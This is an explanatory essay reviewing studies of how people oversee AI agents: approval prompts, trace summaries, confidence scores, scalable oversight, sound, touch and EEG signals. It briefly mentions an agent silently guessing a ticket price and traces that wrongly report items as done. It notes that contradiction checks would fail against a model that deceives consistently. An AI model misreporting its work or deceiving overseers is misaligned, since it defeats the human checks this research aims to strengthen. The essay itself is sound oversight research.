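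Prompts also seem worthwhile when the stakes are high. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on, themselves. It conceded in its earlier article that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. But such people can be hard to find, as developers of safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than other developers did.

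People do hesitate when a prompt makes the stakes obvious. In the permissions study, participants withheld their Social Security numbers 46% of the time even when the task required them. A user can tell what she stands to lose when she reads "Social Security number", but not when she reads `python3 setup.py`. This suggests keeping prompts for irreversible actions whose effects a short prompt can describe. The experimental file system that Zhong and colleagues built works roughly this way. It sets aside an agent's changes to files so the user can review or discard them later, but it asks her before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can take back a leaked password.

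## Do people find more errors when they are shown more of the work?

Approval prompts often leave out information the overseer needs. Adding detail sometimes helps, but experiments have more often found that it makes people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

Suppose someone asks an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. The agent cannot find the price of a child's ticket, so it guesses one. The next table shows five ways of presenting the result, with reading times at 250 words a minute.

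| Signal | What it shows | Reading time | Why the guess could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | The amount saved | 1 second | The amount is plausible |
| Confidence score | The chance that the answer is right | 1 second more | A score does not show which step is doubtful |
| Explanation of 100 words | Reasons for the answer | 24 seconds | The arithmetic is sound, given the guessed price |
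| Summary of 250 words | The main steps | 1 minute | "Collected ticket prices" covers both finding and guessing |
| Full trace of 10,000 words | Every recorded step | 40 minutes | The guess is one line among hundreds |

Designers choose how much detail to remove. Narayanan and Feigh call this information abstraction in *Designing for Oversight* (2026, cited in Gaube et al.), an empirical study of people supervising decision-making teams.

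### Checking an agent's trace

The aquarium question comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that works in a web browser. Its trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, screenshots and summaries of groups of actions.

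In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it while it worked. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

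Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several checked it only if the final answer seemed odd, so a plausible guess would give them no reason to check. The trace could also be wrong. One participant who had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order read in the trace that all three items were in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary justified the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, which of them the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Each participant judged nine finished answers, three with each kind of summary. Two of every three answers were wrong.

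| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants took about a third longer with the specification than with the flowchart, but they caught 15 of 23 wrong answers with the specification and 9 of 23 with the flowchart. With so few judgments, that difference could be due to chance. Each kind of summary also had its own tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier.

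Participants' comments suggest a reason for the gap, though. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows little besides the process, so it hides mistakes in how the agent carried out a sensible step. But participants also needed to see the process to understand the other information. Some found the specification confusing because it listed separate facts without their context, and participants went back to the original trace more often when using the specification than when using the other two summaries.

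### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The researchers then redesigned the trace, keeping every step and adding a specification beside it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant line and screenshot, with the evidence highlighted. Participants could also open the web page that the agent had used.

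Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the original trace and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer. The next table shows counts calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
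| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time, when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting two more correct answers. The error detection rate was 54% with either trace, but participants who caught an error did so 15% faster with the redesigned one.

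The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, participants felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a hesitant approval was a sign of a possible error. With the redesigned trace, they felt equally sure in both cases. An employer who sent only hesitant approvals to a second reviewer would have lost most of the benefit of that second review.

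The study was small, so these estimates are imprecise. The true effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the time saved on caught errors could be due to chance. The rise in confidence on missed errors is barely distinguishable from zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also note that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. People would rarely do this in everyday use.

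The green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. If neither the text nor the screenshots revealed the mistake, rearranging them could not reveal it (by the data-processing inequality), and participants would have had to look outside the trace to find it.

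### Explanations of the answer

Early experiments found that people made better decisions with an AI's explained recommendation than they made alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this doesn't show that explanations help people notice when an AI's reasoning is bad, as they are supposed to. In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them tell when to disagree.

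Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most, and for the logic questions it was a written argument.

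People working with the AI, with or without explanations, did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding an explanation did not significantly improve results over showing just the confidence score. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The score took a second to read, much less time than an explanation.

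In a pilot study with the beer reviews, wrong recommendations did less harm when the highlights covered the evidence for both possible answers. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, highlighting only the praise makes it easy to stop reading before the complaint.

Language models can now write a fluent rationale for almost any recommendation, but these rationales do not seem to help people find more errors. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the company Okoone, describes an academic experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some had no AI help, some saw a recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale made the recommendation more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate. Four experts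 decided which decisions counted as correct, though experts can reasonably disagree about which inventions should go forward.

Other results are more favourable to explanations. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2023 paper titled *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Gaube and colleagues (2023) reported that correct, explained advice helped physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays. But Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect advice in a personnel selection task.

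The findings may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. A highlighted word shows what influenced the AI, but not whether it should have. If an explanation points to a particular bone in an X-ray, a physician can look at that bone. In a think-aloud study by Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky, people's reliance on a language model's answers also depended on whether it gave sources and whether its explanations were inconsistent. Inconsistencies are easy to notice, but a wrong answer may not contain any.

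### What a confidence score is worth

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers a score of 90%, about 90 of them are right. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average score − accuracy|

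A score also needs to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call this discrimination and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The next table compares three imaginary systems that each answer 1,000 questions and get 750 right. Ties count as half when calculating discrimination.

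| System | Scores | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% for all 1,000 | 750 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Well calibrated | 90% for 700 answers, 40% for 300 | 630 of the 700, 120 of the 300 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Overconfident | 99% for 700 answers, 80% for 300 | 630 of the 700, 120 of the 300 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

Suppose an overseer has time to check 300 answers. The uniform scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help her choose which answers to check, so she would pick at random and find about 75 of the 250 wrong ones. With either of the other systems, she could check the 300 answers with the lowest scores and find 180 wrong ones. The overconfident system works just as well for this because her choice depends only on the order of the scores.

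Calibration matters when a reviewer decides whether to check an answer at all. She might accept an answer because it has a score of 80%, when it has only a 40% chance of being right. However well she uses the scores, 70 of the highest-scored answers are still wrong.

### Longer answers and honest wording

Most users of a language model never see such a score, so they judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this by asking 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. The questions were either multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia. The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence, based on the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

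The models' internal confidence had a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

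A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", had a median of nine. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

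The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge what they were reading, so the result shows what happens when readers cannot check the content. An overseer whose agent knows more than she does is in the same position. A physicist who reads a long explanation of a collision between two carts, however, may spot a mistake that a nine-word answer would hide. The models are old, but the effect of length may well persist, because it has more to do with readers than with models.

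The experiment also varied whether the model's answer was worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence followed this wording closely. To simulate a model that describes its uncertainty accurately, the researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

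However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell when to doubt the model but not what to answer instead. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Honest wording would be more useful to an overseer who can refuse an action or ask someone else, because neither requires knowing the right answer.

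### Highlighting the doubtful part

Highlighting can show people where to look for errors, which a score for a whole answer cannot, but its effect depends on what it marks. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the highlights marked the words that had influenced the AI. In the redesigned trace, they marked the evidence for each requirement. Neither set of highlights showed how uncertain the model was about each passage.

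Highlighting evidence makes it easier to find. One participant, who had struggled to find a small piece of information on a crowded screenshot in the original trace, found the highlights especially helpful. But people who see evidence for an answer can also stop checking too early. In the earlier study of summaries, a participant accepted a wrong answer after noting that all the information they would have relied on was there.

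The assumptions and question marks in the specification came closer to showing where the agent was uncertain. Participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant liked the specification best because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other summaries sounded more confident than the agent's work justified. In the aquarium example, a note that the agent had assumed a child's price after finding none would direct the reader to the error.

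When the AI's confidence was high, Bansal's team showed people an explanation for only its recommended answer. Otherwise, the team also showed them an explanation for the alternative. There were signs that people then agreed with the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

Highlights based on a model's uncertainty would have the same limits as its confidence scores. They would not mark a guess that the model makes with full confidence. If the highlights covered 30% of a text and contained 72% of its errors, as the low scores do in the table above, an overseer who read only the highlighted parts would save 70% of her reading time. She would also miss at least 28% of the errors, and the unmarked text would look safer than it was.

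### When the model helps people check its own claims

A model could help the overseer investigate the doubtful parts instead of marking them. This idea comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In an encouraging early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone.

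Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data from that experiment and found the results less encouraging. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not. Recchia's team therefore ran two studies on subjects few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban.

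In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two options. They made a guess, questioned the model and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked it directly, it answered exactly three of the four questions correctly. Before questioning the model, half of the participants also read its argument for each option.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, but failed to accept roughly 100 of its 576 right answers. Even a fairly careful person can introduce more errors than they correct when checking a system that is usually right.

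Reading arguments for both options did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. But people who read the arguments were swayed less by the model's answer. The odds they gave it rose about threefold during the task, compared with fivefold for the others. They were also right more often on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the cases that matter most for oversight. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

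The 72 successes were partly luck. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one earlier. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking several questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

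### Sixteen hours of research

The second study gave people far more time and let them research the questions online. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers each, with about 20 minutes per question. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had written the answers and explained its reasoning, and 75% of the answers were right. Half of the freelancers also received guidelines from GPT-4 for checking each answer. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, the guidelines gave high priority to looking up the verbs in the two candidate translations.

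The freelancers with guidelines were right 73% of the time and those without were right 74% of the time. Both groups would have been about as accurate if they had accepted every answer without checking it. Ten more people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of these ten scored higher than any of the 106, and two scored lower than almost all of them. This suggests that the researcher's own skill may matter more than either kind of help, though a sample of ten is only weak evidence.

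The guidelines may have failed because they were not very good. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a layperson in a useful direction. But for every wrong answer, at least one suggestion seemed likely to help, so the freelancers could have found the error by following the right one. In the first group of participants, those with guidelines did slightly worse than those without. That difference disappeared in a later, smaller group, whose members earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and could stop researching once they reached a conclusion.

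Research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence grew more when it was right. The bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people who confirm a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too.

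An overseer of a coding agent could make the same mistake. She might verify that the agent edited the files it listed and ran the tests it mentioned, and so become more confident that the checkout page works. But she still wouldn't know whether the agent misunderstood how refunds work.

### When more detail is worth reading

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available to the overseer, that she notice it, and that she interpret it correctly. Extra detail makes more information available, but it can make the relevant part harder to notice. If she lacks the knowledge to interpret the detail, it may only reassure her.

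People are therefore unlikely to find steadily more errors as they are shown more detail. One well-chosen fact can be enough for a sound decision, and further text can make that fact harder to notice. Nobody has measured the effect across the full range of detail for a single task, and the level that works best would probably differ between an expert and a novice.

How easily the overseer can check a claim that might be wrong matters more than how much detail she sees. If the aquarium's ticket page takes a minute to read, an overseer who knows that the child's price is a guess can check it forty times faster than she could read the trace. The page also gives her evidence that does not depend on the agent's account. The links to web pages in the redesigned trace were therefore a sensible addition, even though the redesign as a whole did not raise the detection rate.

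Easy checks can also draw attention away from errors. Participants using the two traces often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. These checks had clear answers, but a sum can be added correctly and still include an invented price. A designer should make it easiest to check the claims that are both likely to be wrong and important to the result.

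Some claims cannot be checked quickly. The freelancers could not settle many questions of law or surgery in 20 minutes, whatever they read. Checking can even be harder than doing the work. Recchia and colleagues cite research by Sinha and co-authors in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they could write a correct one from scratch. In such cases, an overseer may learn more by having someone solve the problem independently and comparing the results than by reading a longer account of the first attempt.

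People also change their minds about what counts as correct. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent had returned five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. Others added requests after seeing the menu. Three people noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices. Listing the agent's assumptions lets the overseer make that choice herself without reading how the agent arrived at them.

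## Can sound, touch or brain signals carry oversight?

A summary or a confidence score helps only an overseer who is looking at it. A developer answering email while an agent works will miss a yellow question mark in another window, but she would probably hear a change of tone. Sound and touch might therefore reduce the neglect that Parasuraman and colleagues found in people with a second task. Brain signals could carry information from the overseer to the system, conveying her objection before she moves a hand.

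### Turning data into sound

Sonification means presenting data as non-speech sound. The designer assigns a feature of the sound to each quantity and chooses a rule that links them. For example, pitch might rise with temperature, while loudness shows how close a hazard is. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note, can show which quantity the listener is hearing.

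Anaesthetists use sonification every day. A pulse oximeter clips onto the patient's finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The monitor beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the oxygen level falls, so an anaesthetist can follow the heart rate and oxygen level while looking at the patient. The falling pitch lets her notice a decline before the oxygen level is low enough to trigger an ordinary alarm.

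People notice a drop in pitch more easily than they can identify the new pitch. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviews experiments in which people identified single tones by pitch. They took in about 2.5 bits per tone, enough to tell roughly six pitches apart without error. When the tones varied in six ways at once, including loudness, duration and location, the figure rose to 7.2 bits, or about 150 distinguishable tones. Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues found in *Effectiveness of Enhanced Pulse Oximetry Sonifications for Conveying Oxygen Saturation Ranges* (2017) that listeners also judged a patient's oxygen range more accurately when the pulse oximeter's beep changed in timbre and tremor as well as in pitch.

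Sound is useful mainly because it leaves the eyes free, not because it carries more information than reading, which for an ordinary reader is about 20 bits per second. A coding agent could make a tick for each file it reads, a click for each edit and a low chord whenever it sends data over the internet. The developer would notice a chord during a job that should involve only edits. But copying customer records into a public folder would sound like copying anything else. A program could give that action its own sound only if it detected the danger, so the developer would be relying on the program's assessment.

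### Hearing inside a skin-cancer classifier

Sound could also convey more of a classifier's computation than its label does. *Dermoscopy diagnosis of cancerous lesions utilizing dual deep learning algorithms* (Walker, Rehg and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that labels magnified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Just before labelling an image, the network represents it as 1,024 numbers, called activations. The label reduces these to one bit, so a sound based on the activations could give a doctor information that the label leaves out.

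The researchers' program sorted the activations into clusters and gave each cluster a pitch. It used loudness, timbre and duration to warn of malignancy. The resulting clip lasted three to five seconds and reflected how the lesion compared with groups of known lesions. The program used a buzzing sawtooth wave for images that the classifier had labelled malignant, so part of the clip only repeated the classifier's verdict.

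The team expected doctors to diagnose by ear, as they do with a stethoscope. The team says this worked during development, but clinics were too noisy. For the clinical study, a person instead looked at a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. A lesion counted as malignant if its spectrogram contained frequencies above 3,000 hertz or at least four sawtooth spikes. Walker and colleagues compared both methods with biopsies of 63 lesions that a dermatologist had found suspicious. The next table gives the counts and the d′ calculated from them.

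| | Classifier's label | Spectrogram read by eye |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions caught, of 28 | 14 | 24 |
| Benign lesions wrongly flagged, of 35 | 3 | 11 |
| Correct overall, of 63 | 46 | 48 |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The spectrogram caught ten more malignant lesions than the classifier but also raised eight more false alarms, and the two methods hardly differ in d′. Most of the gain may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging lesions. In the standard model of signal detection, the classifier could also have caught 24 lesions if its threshold were lower, with about 13 false alarms instead of the spectrogram's 11. With so few lesions, a difference of two false alarms is weak evidence that the spectrogram is better.

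The paper's summary gives a sensitivity of 86% (the share of malignant lesions detected) and a specificity of 91% (the share of benign lesions correctly left alone), but the first figure comes from the spectrograms and the second from the classifier. No simple rule for combining the two verdicts achieves both. If a doctor removed every lesion that either method flagged, she would leave at most 69% of the benign ones alone. If she removed only those that both flagged, she would catch at most half of the malignant ones.

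Laboratory results were much better, but the 482 test images came from the database the team had used to build the classifier. Half of the 28 "malignant" lesions in the clinic were unusual moles that can resemble melanoma but are not cancer, and only two were melanomas. Several of the researchers also had a financial interest in the system.

Later versions gave the sound to another neural network. In *Skin cancer detection by deep learning and sound analysis algorithms* (Dascalu and David, 2019), which drew on the same registered trial, a second network classified the clips from 73 patients. With images from a cheap magnifier, it caught 92% of malignant lesions but cleared only 42% of benign ones. Dascalu, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis*, combined an image network and a sound network into one system to advise the doctor whether to remove the lesion. It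 was right for 88% of images taken with a dermoscope, a specialist magnifier, and 75% of smartphone images. The study compared the two kinds of camera, so its figures do not show what the sound contributed.

None of the three studies measured how well anyone diagnosed by listening. They give some reason to think that a classifier's activations contain useful information beyond its label, but they do not show that a doctor can hear that information, and the 2021 system gives the doctor only a one-bit signal.

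### Listening to a team of robots

In *The Ballad of the Bots* (Simmons, Bremner and colleagues, 2024), operators could get live readings of radiation, temperature and flammable gas only through sound. The researchers worked with Sellafield, a British nuclear company, on a virtual-reality simulation in which four robots explore a contaminated chamber. The robots move by themselves, but the operator can redirect them. She has to label highly hazardous objects and keep the robots from damage.

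The team compared two sets of sounds. One used familiar associations, such as Geiger counter clicks for radiation and a hiss like gas in a pipe. The other followed common practice in sonification research, as the next table shows.

| Hazard | Sound based on familiar associations | Conventional sound |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Clicks that come faster | A tone that rises in pitch over two octaves |
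| Flammable gas | Hisses that come closer together | Noise that pulses faster, from 0.5 to 10 times a second |
| Temperature | A steady low tone that wavers faster | A buzz that becomes brighter |

In early trials, operators could not easily separate the sounds of four robots reporting at once, especially when several were measuring the same hazard. The designers therefore limited live readings to one robot at a time. For the others, the operator got short notifications and an alarm if a robot was in serious danger. Three hazards and four robots could still produce twelve alarms at once, so the system synchronised the alarms and turned down the other sounds. Limiting live readings to one robot brings back the problem of choosing what to watch, because the operator cannot hear gradual changes around the other three.

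Fifty people used the system, half with each set of sounds. Those who heard the familiar sounds reported more mental effort, averaging 69 on a 100-point scale, compared with 54 for the conventional set. They also found the system slightly less predictable. However, in written comments, six of the 15 people who described the conventional sounds said they had trouble telling some of them apart, while none of the 15 who described the familiar sounds reported this problem.

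Simmons and colleagues had planned to measure how accurately people labelled the hazards, but dropped this during pilot tests because participants disagreed about what counted as highly hazardous and varied a lot in how well they could work the controls. A second, online study tested the sounds by themselves. Participants watched a marker move across the screen while a sound rose and fell, then paused the video where they thought the reading was highest. The gas hiss produced larger errors than three of the other five sounds, but neither set of sounds was clearly better overall. The analysis left out eight of the 48 participants because their errors were extreme, so it probably overstates how well an ordinary listener would do.

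Every participant heard one of the two sets of sounds, and nobody did the task with the same readings on a dial, so the study cannot show that sound helped. It does suggest that sound can be tiring, since 77% of those with the conventional set and 58% of those with the familiar set said they would not be happy to hear the sounds all day at work.

*Hearing the Robot's Mind* (Arreghini, Paolillo and colleagues, 2024), a smaller experiment, did compare sound with silence. A robot offered chocolates to passers-by and continuously estimated the chance that each would take one. Its tone grew louder and higher as the estimate rose, and shook when the estimate fell. Ten people tried the robot both ways and rated their understanding of its behaviour at 4.5 out of 5 with the sound and 3.8 without it. They rated the sound's pleasantness at only 2.4. Some people who watched a video of the robot compared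 the noise to an alarm or a cornered animal.

This comes closer to overseeing an AI system, because the listener hears a model's confidence as it changes. But Arreghini and colleagues asked people how well they understood the robot, not whether they could tell when its estimate was wrong. People can feel surer about a system without catching more of its errors, as happened with the redesigned trace in the last section.

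### Vibration and steering forces

Touch is harder to miss than a small light and, unlike sound, does not disturb other people in the room. Researchers have tested it extensively in cars. In *Take-over Again* (Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2017), 24 people rode in a simulated automated car that sometimes signaled them to take control and avoid a stationary vehicle. The signal was a sound, a vibration in the seat, or both.

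Drivers touched the steering wheel sooner when they got both signals than when they got only the vibration, but their braking and lane-change times did not differ significantly. Touching the wheel earlier has limited value if the driver still needs the same time to see what is wrong.

The experiment also tested whether drivers could use the signal to work out where to go. Some requests came only from the left or right side of the seat or loudspeakers. Almost all drivers passed the obstacle on the left regardless, and most did not realise that some of the signals had a direction. The researchers had not explained this to them, and doing so might well have helped. But the result shows that people can miss information in a signal even when, as with the vibration here, the signal gets their attention.

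In what Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2012) call *Haptic Shared Control*, the driver feels the automation turning the steering wheel and can push back if she disagrees. Her push takes effect immediately, and it can be weak or strong, so it conveys more than a choice between "allow" and "refuse". This works because the driver and the automation control the same physical quantity, whereas a decision about whether to delete a database has no obvious quantity for a person and an AI system to control together.

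Touch does not always make much difference, even in physical work. Simmons and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators moved objects with a remotely controlled robot. Collision alerts by sound or touch had a small effect, and a three-dimensional view had the largest. Seeing how to avoid a collision probably helped the operators more than being alerted to one.

### Detecting an objection in the brain

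When a person perceives an error, her brain produces a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. It appears within about half a second and does not require her to speak or move. It can follow her own mistake or one she sees a machine make.

Researchers record the response with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to measure changes of a few millionths of a volt. They need an event with a clear starting time, such as a robot's arm turning towards the wrong object. Averaging the recordings from many such events shows a typical pattern of dips and peaks. In a single recording, blinks, muscle movements and other brain activity can hide the pattern, so researchers train a decoder, usually a small neural network, on labelled examples to estimate the chance that a recording contains an error response.

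Researchers had already used these responses to correct simple brain-controlled devices. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), an influential demonstration, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used them to correct an industrial robot. The robot chose between two objects while an untrained volunteer watched. If the decoder detected an error response, the robot switched to the other object. When the decoder misread the volunteer, the robot's mistake could evoke a second error response. In later analysis, the researchers found that using this second response greatly improved the decoder's accuracy.

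In a follow-up, DelPreto and colleagues also let people correct a robot with hand gestures, detected from muscle activity in the forearm. According to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where they worked, the robot chose the right target 70% of the time by itself and more than 97% of the time with supervision. Because the system combined both signals, the improvement should not be credited to brain signals alone. A deliberate gesture is much easier to decode than a brain response, and the robot can use it to identify the right target as well as to detect the mistake.

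### From brain response to reward

Error responses can also help train a robot. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward, a number the designer's program calculates. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) calculate part of the reward from EEG, so people do not have to press a button or rate the robot's behaviour.

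Their decoder takes a two-second recording from 32 electrodes and estimates the probability that it contains an error response. The reward is

reward = 1 − probability of an error response

The robot receives a reward of 0.2 if the decoder is 80% sure that the person perceived an error, and 0.9 if the decoder is only 10% sure. The program multiplies this reward by a chosen weight and adds it to the rewards for finishing the task and the penalties for collisions.

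Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of reward for a simulated robotic arm that had to move a can to a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward also measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path, which takes a designer a lot of work to specify. The third combined the sparse reward with the decoded brain responses of 12 people.

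| Reward | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% |
| Sparse, plus brain responses | 39% |
| Dense | 54% |

For most people, the decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time. It had learned from other participants' recordings, so a new user might not need a long calibration session. Results varied a lot between people and between training runs. Of the three weights tried for the brain responses, the highest led to the fastest learning and the best final performance.

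However, Kim and colleagues gave this robot feedback by replaying EEG recordings from a 2019 experiment in which people had watched a different robot make mistakes. Nobody watched the new arm, so some rule in the simulation must have determined when it received an "error" recording. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn from feedback as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that people would notice the arm's mistakes or that their responses would stay strong after several hours of watching.

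### What a 75% decoder can carry

Suppose a decoder gives a yes-or-no answer that is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person perceived an error. If both cases are equally common, each answer carries

1 + 0.75 × log<sub>2</sub>0.75 + 0.25 × log<sub>2</sub>0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

At one answer every two seconds, a decoder that is right 75% of the time carries less than 0.1 bits per second, about a hundredth of the ten bits per second at which people can act deliberately. A decoder that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits per answer. A button that the person presses correctly 99% of the time carries 0.92 bits per answer, nearly five times as much as the 75% decoder. But the brain response takes no effort, so a system can collect it when nobody would bother to press a button.

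The decoder is much less useful when errors are rare. If the person perceives an error in one event out of 100, each of the decoder's answers carries only 0.008 bits, and 3% of its alarms are correct. A robot that stopped at every alarm would interrupt a quarter of its correct movements.

A robot that follows an error decoder might perform worse than one that ignores the person. When a robot chooses between two objects and switches whenever the decoder reports an error, its final choice is right only if the decoder is right, assuming the person always recognises the right object. A decoder that is 75% accurate for both right and wrong choices therefore makes the final choice right 75% of the time, however good the first choice was. The decoder improves a robot that would otherwise be right half the time, but harms one that is already right 90% of the time.

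Training can tolerate this noise better than emergency stopping can. Random decoding mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of movements, so the robot can still learn which movements people object to. But a decision to stop a particular movement usually depends on one reading. Successfully training a robot on brain responses therefore doesn't show that the same decoder could act as a safety switch.

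The main limit is that an error response can reveal only what the person has noticed, and a better decoder would not change that. In Anthropic's planted-command study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose they noticed the danger in exactly those cases. A perfect decoder in place of the button would then have flagged the same 13.6%. A decoder that was 75% accurate would have flagged about 32% of the dangerous commands, but also 25% of the harmless ones, giving a d′ of only 0.2. Most of its flags on dangerous commands would have come from misreading testers who had not noticed the danger.

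The brain can register an error that a person does not consciously notice. In *Error-related Brain Potentials Are Differentially Related to Awareness of Response Errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) studied people who were supposed to look away from a flash but sometimes looked towards it. The early part of the brain response to these errors appeared even when people did not realise they had made one, while a later part appeared mainly when they did. A decoder might therefore pick up some errors that an overseer has registered but could not report. But the people in this study knew the rule and had seen the flash. An overseer's brain cannot respond to a leaked password if nothing on the screen reveals the leak, or if the overseer does not understand the command that caused it.

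### Would a faster brain interface help people keep up?

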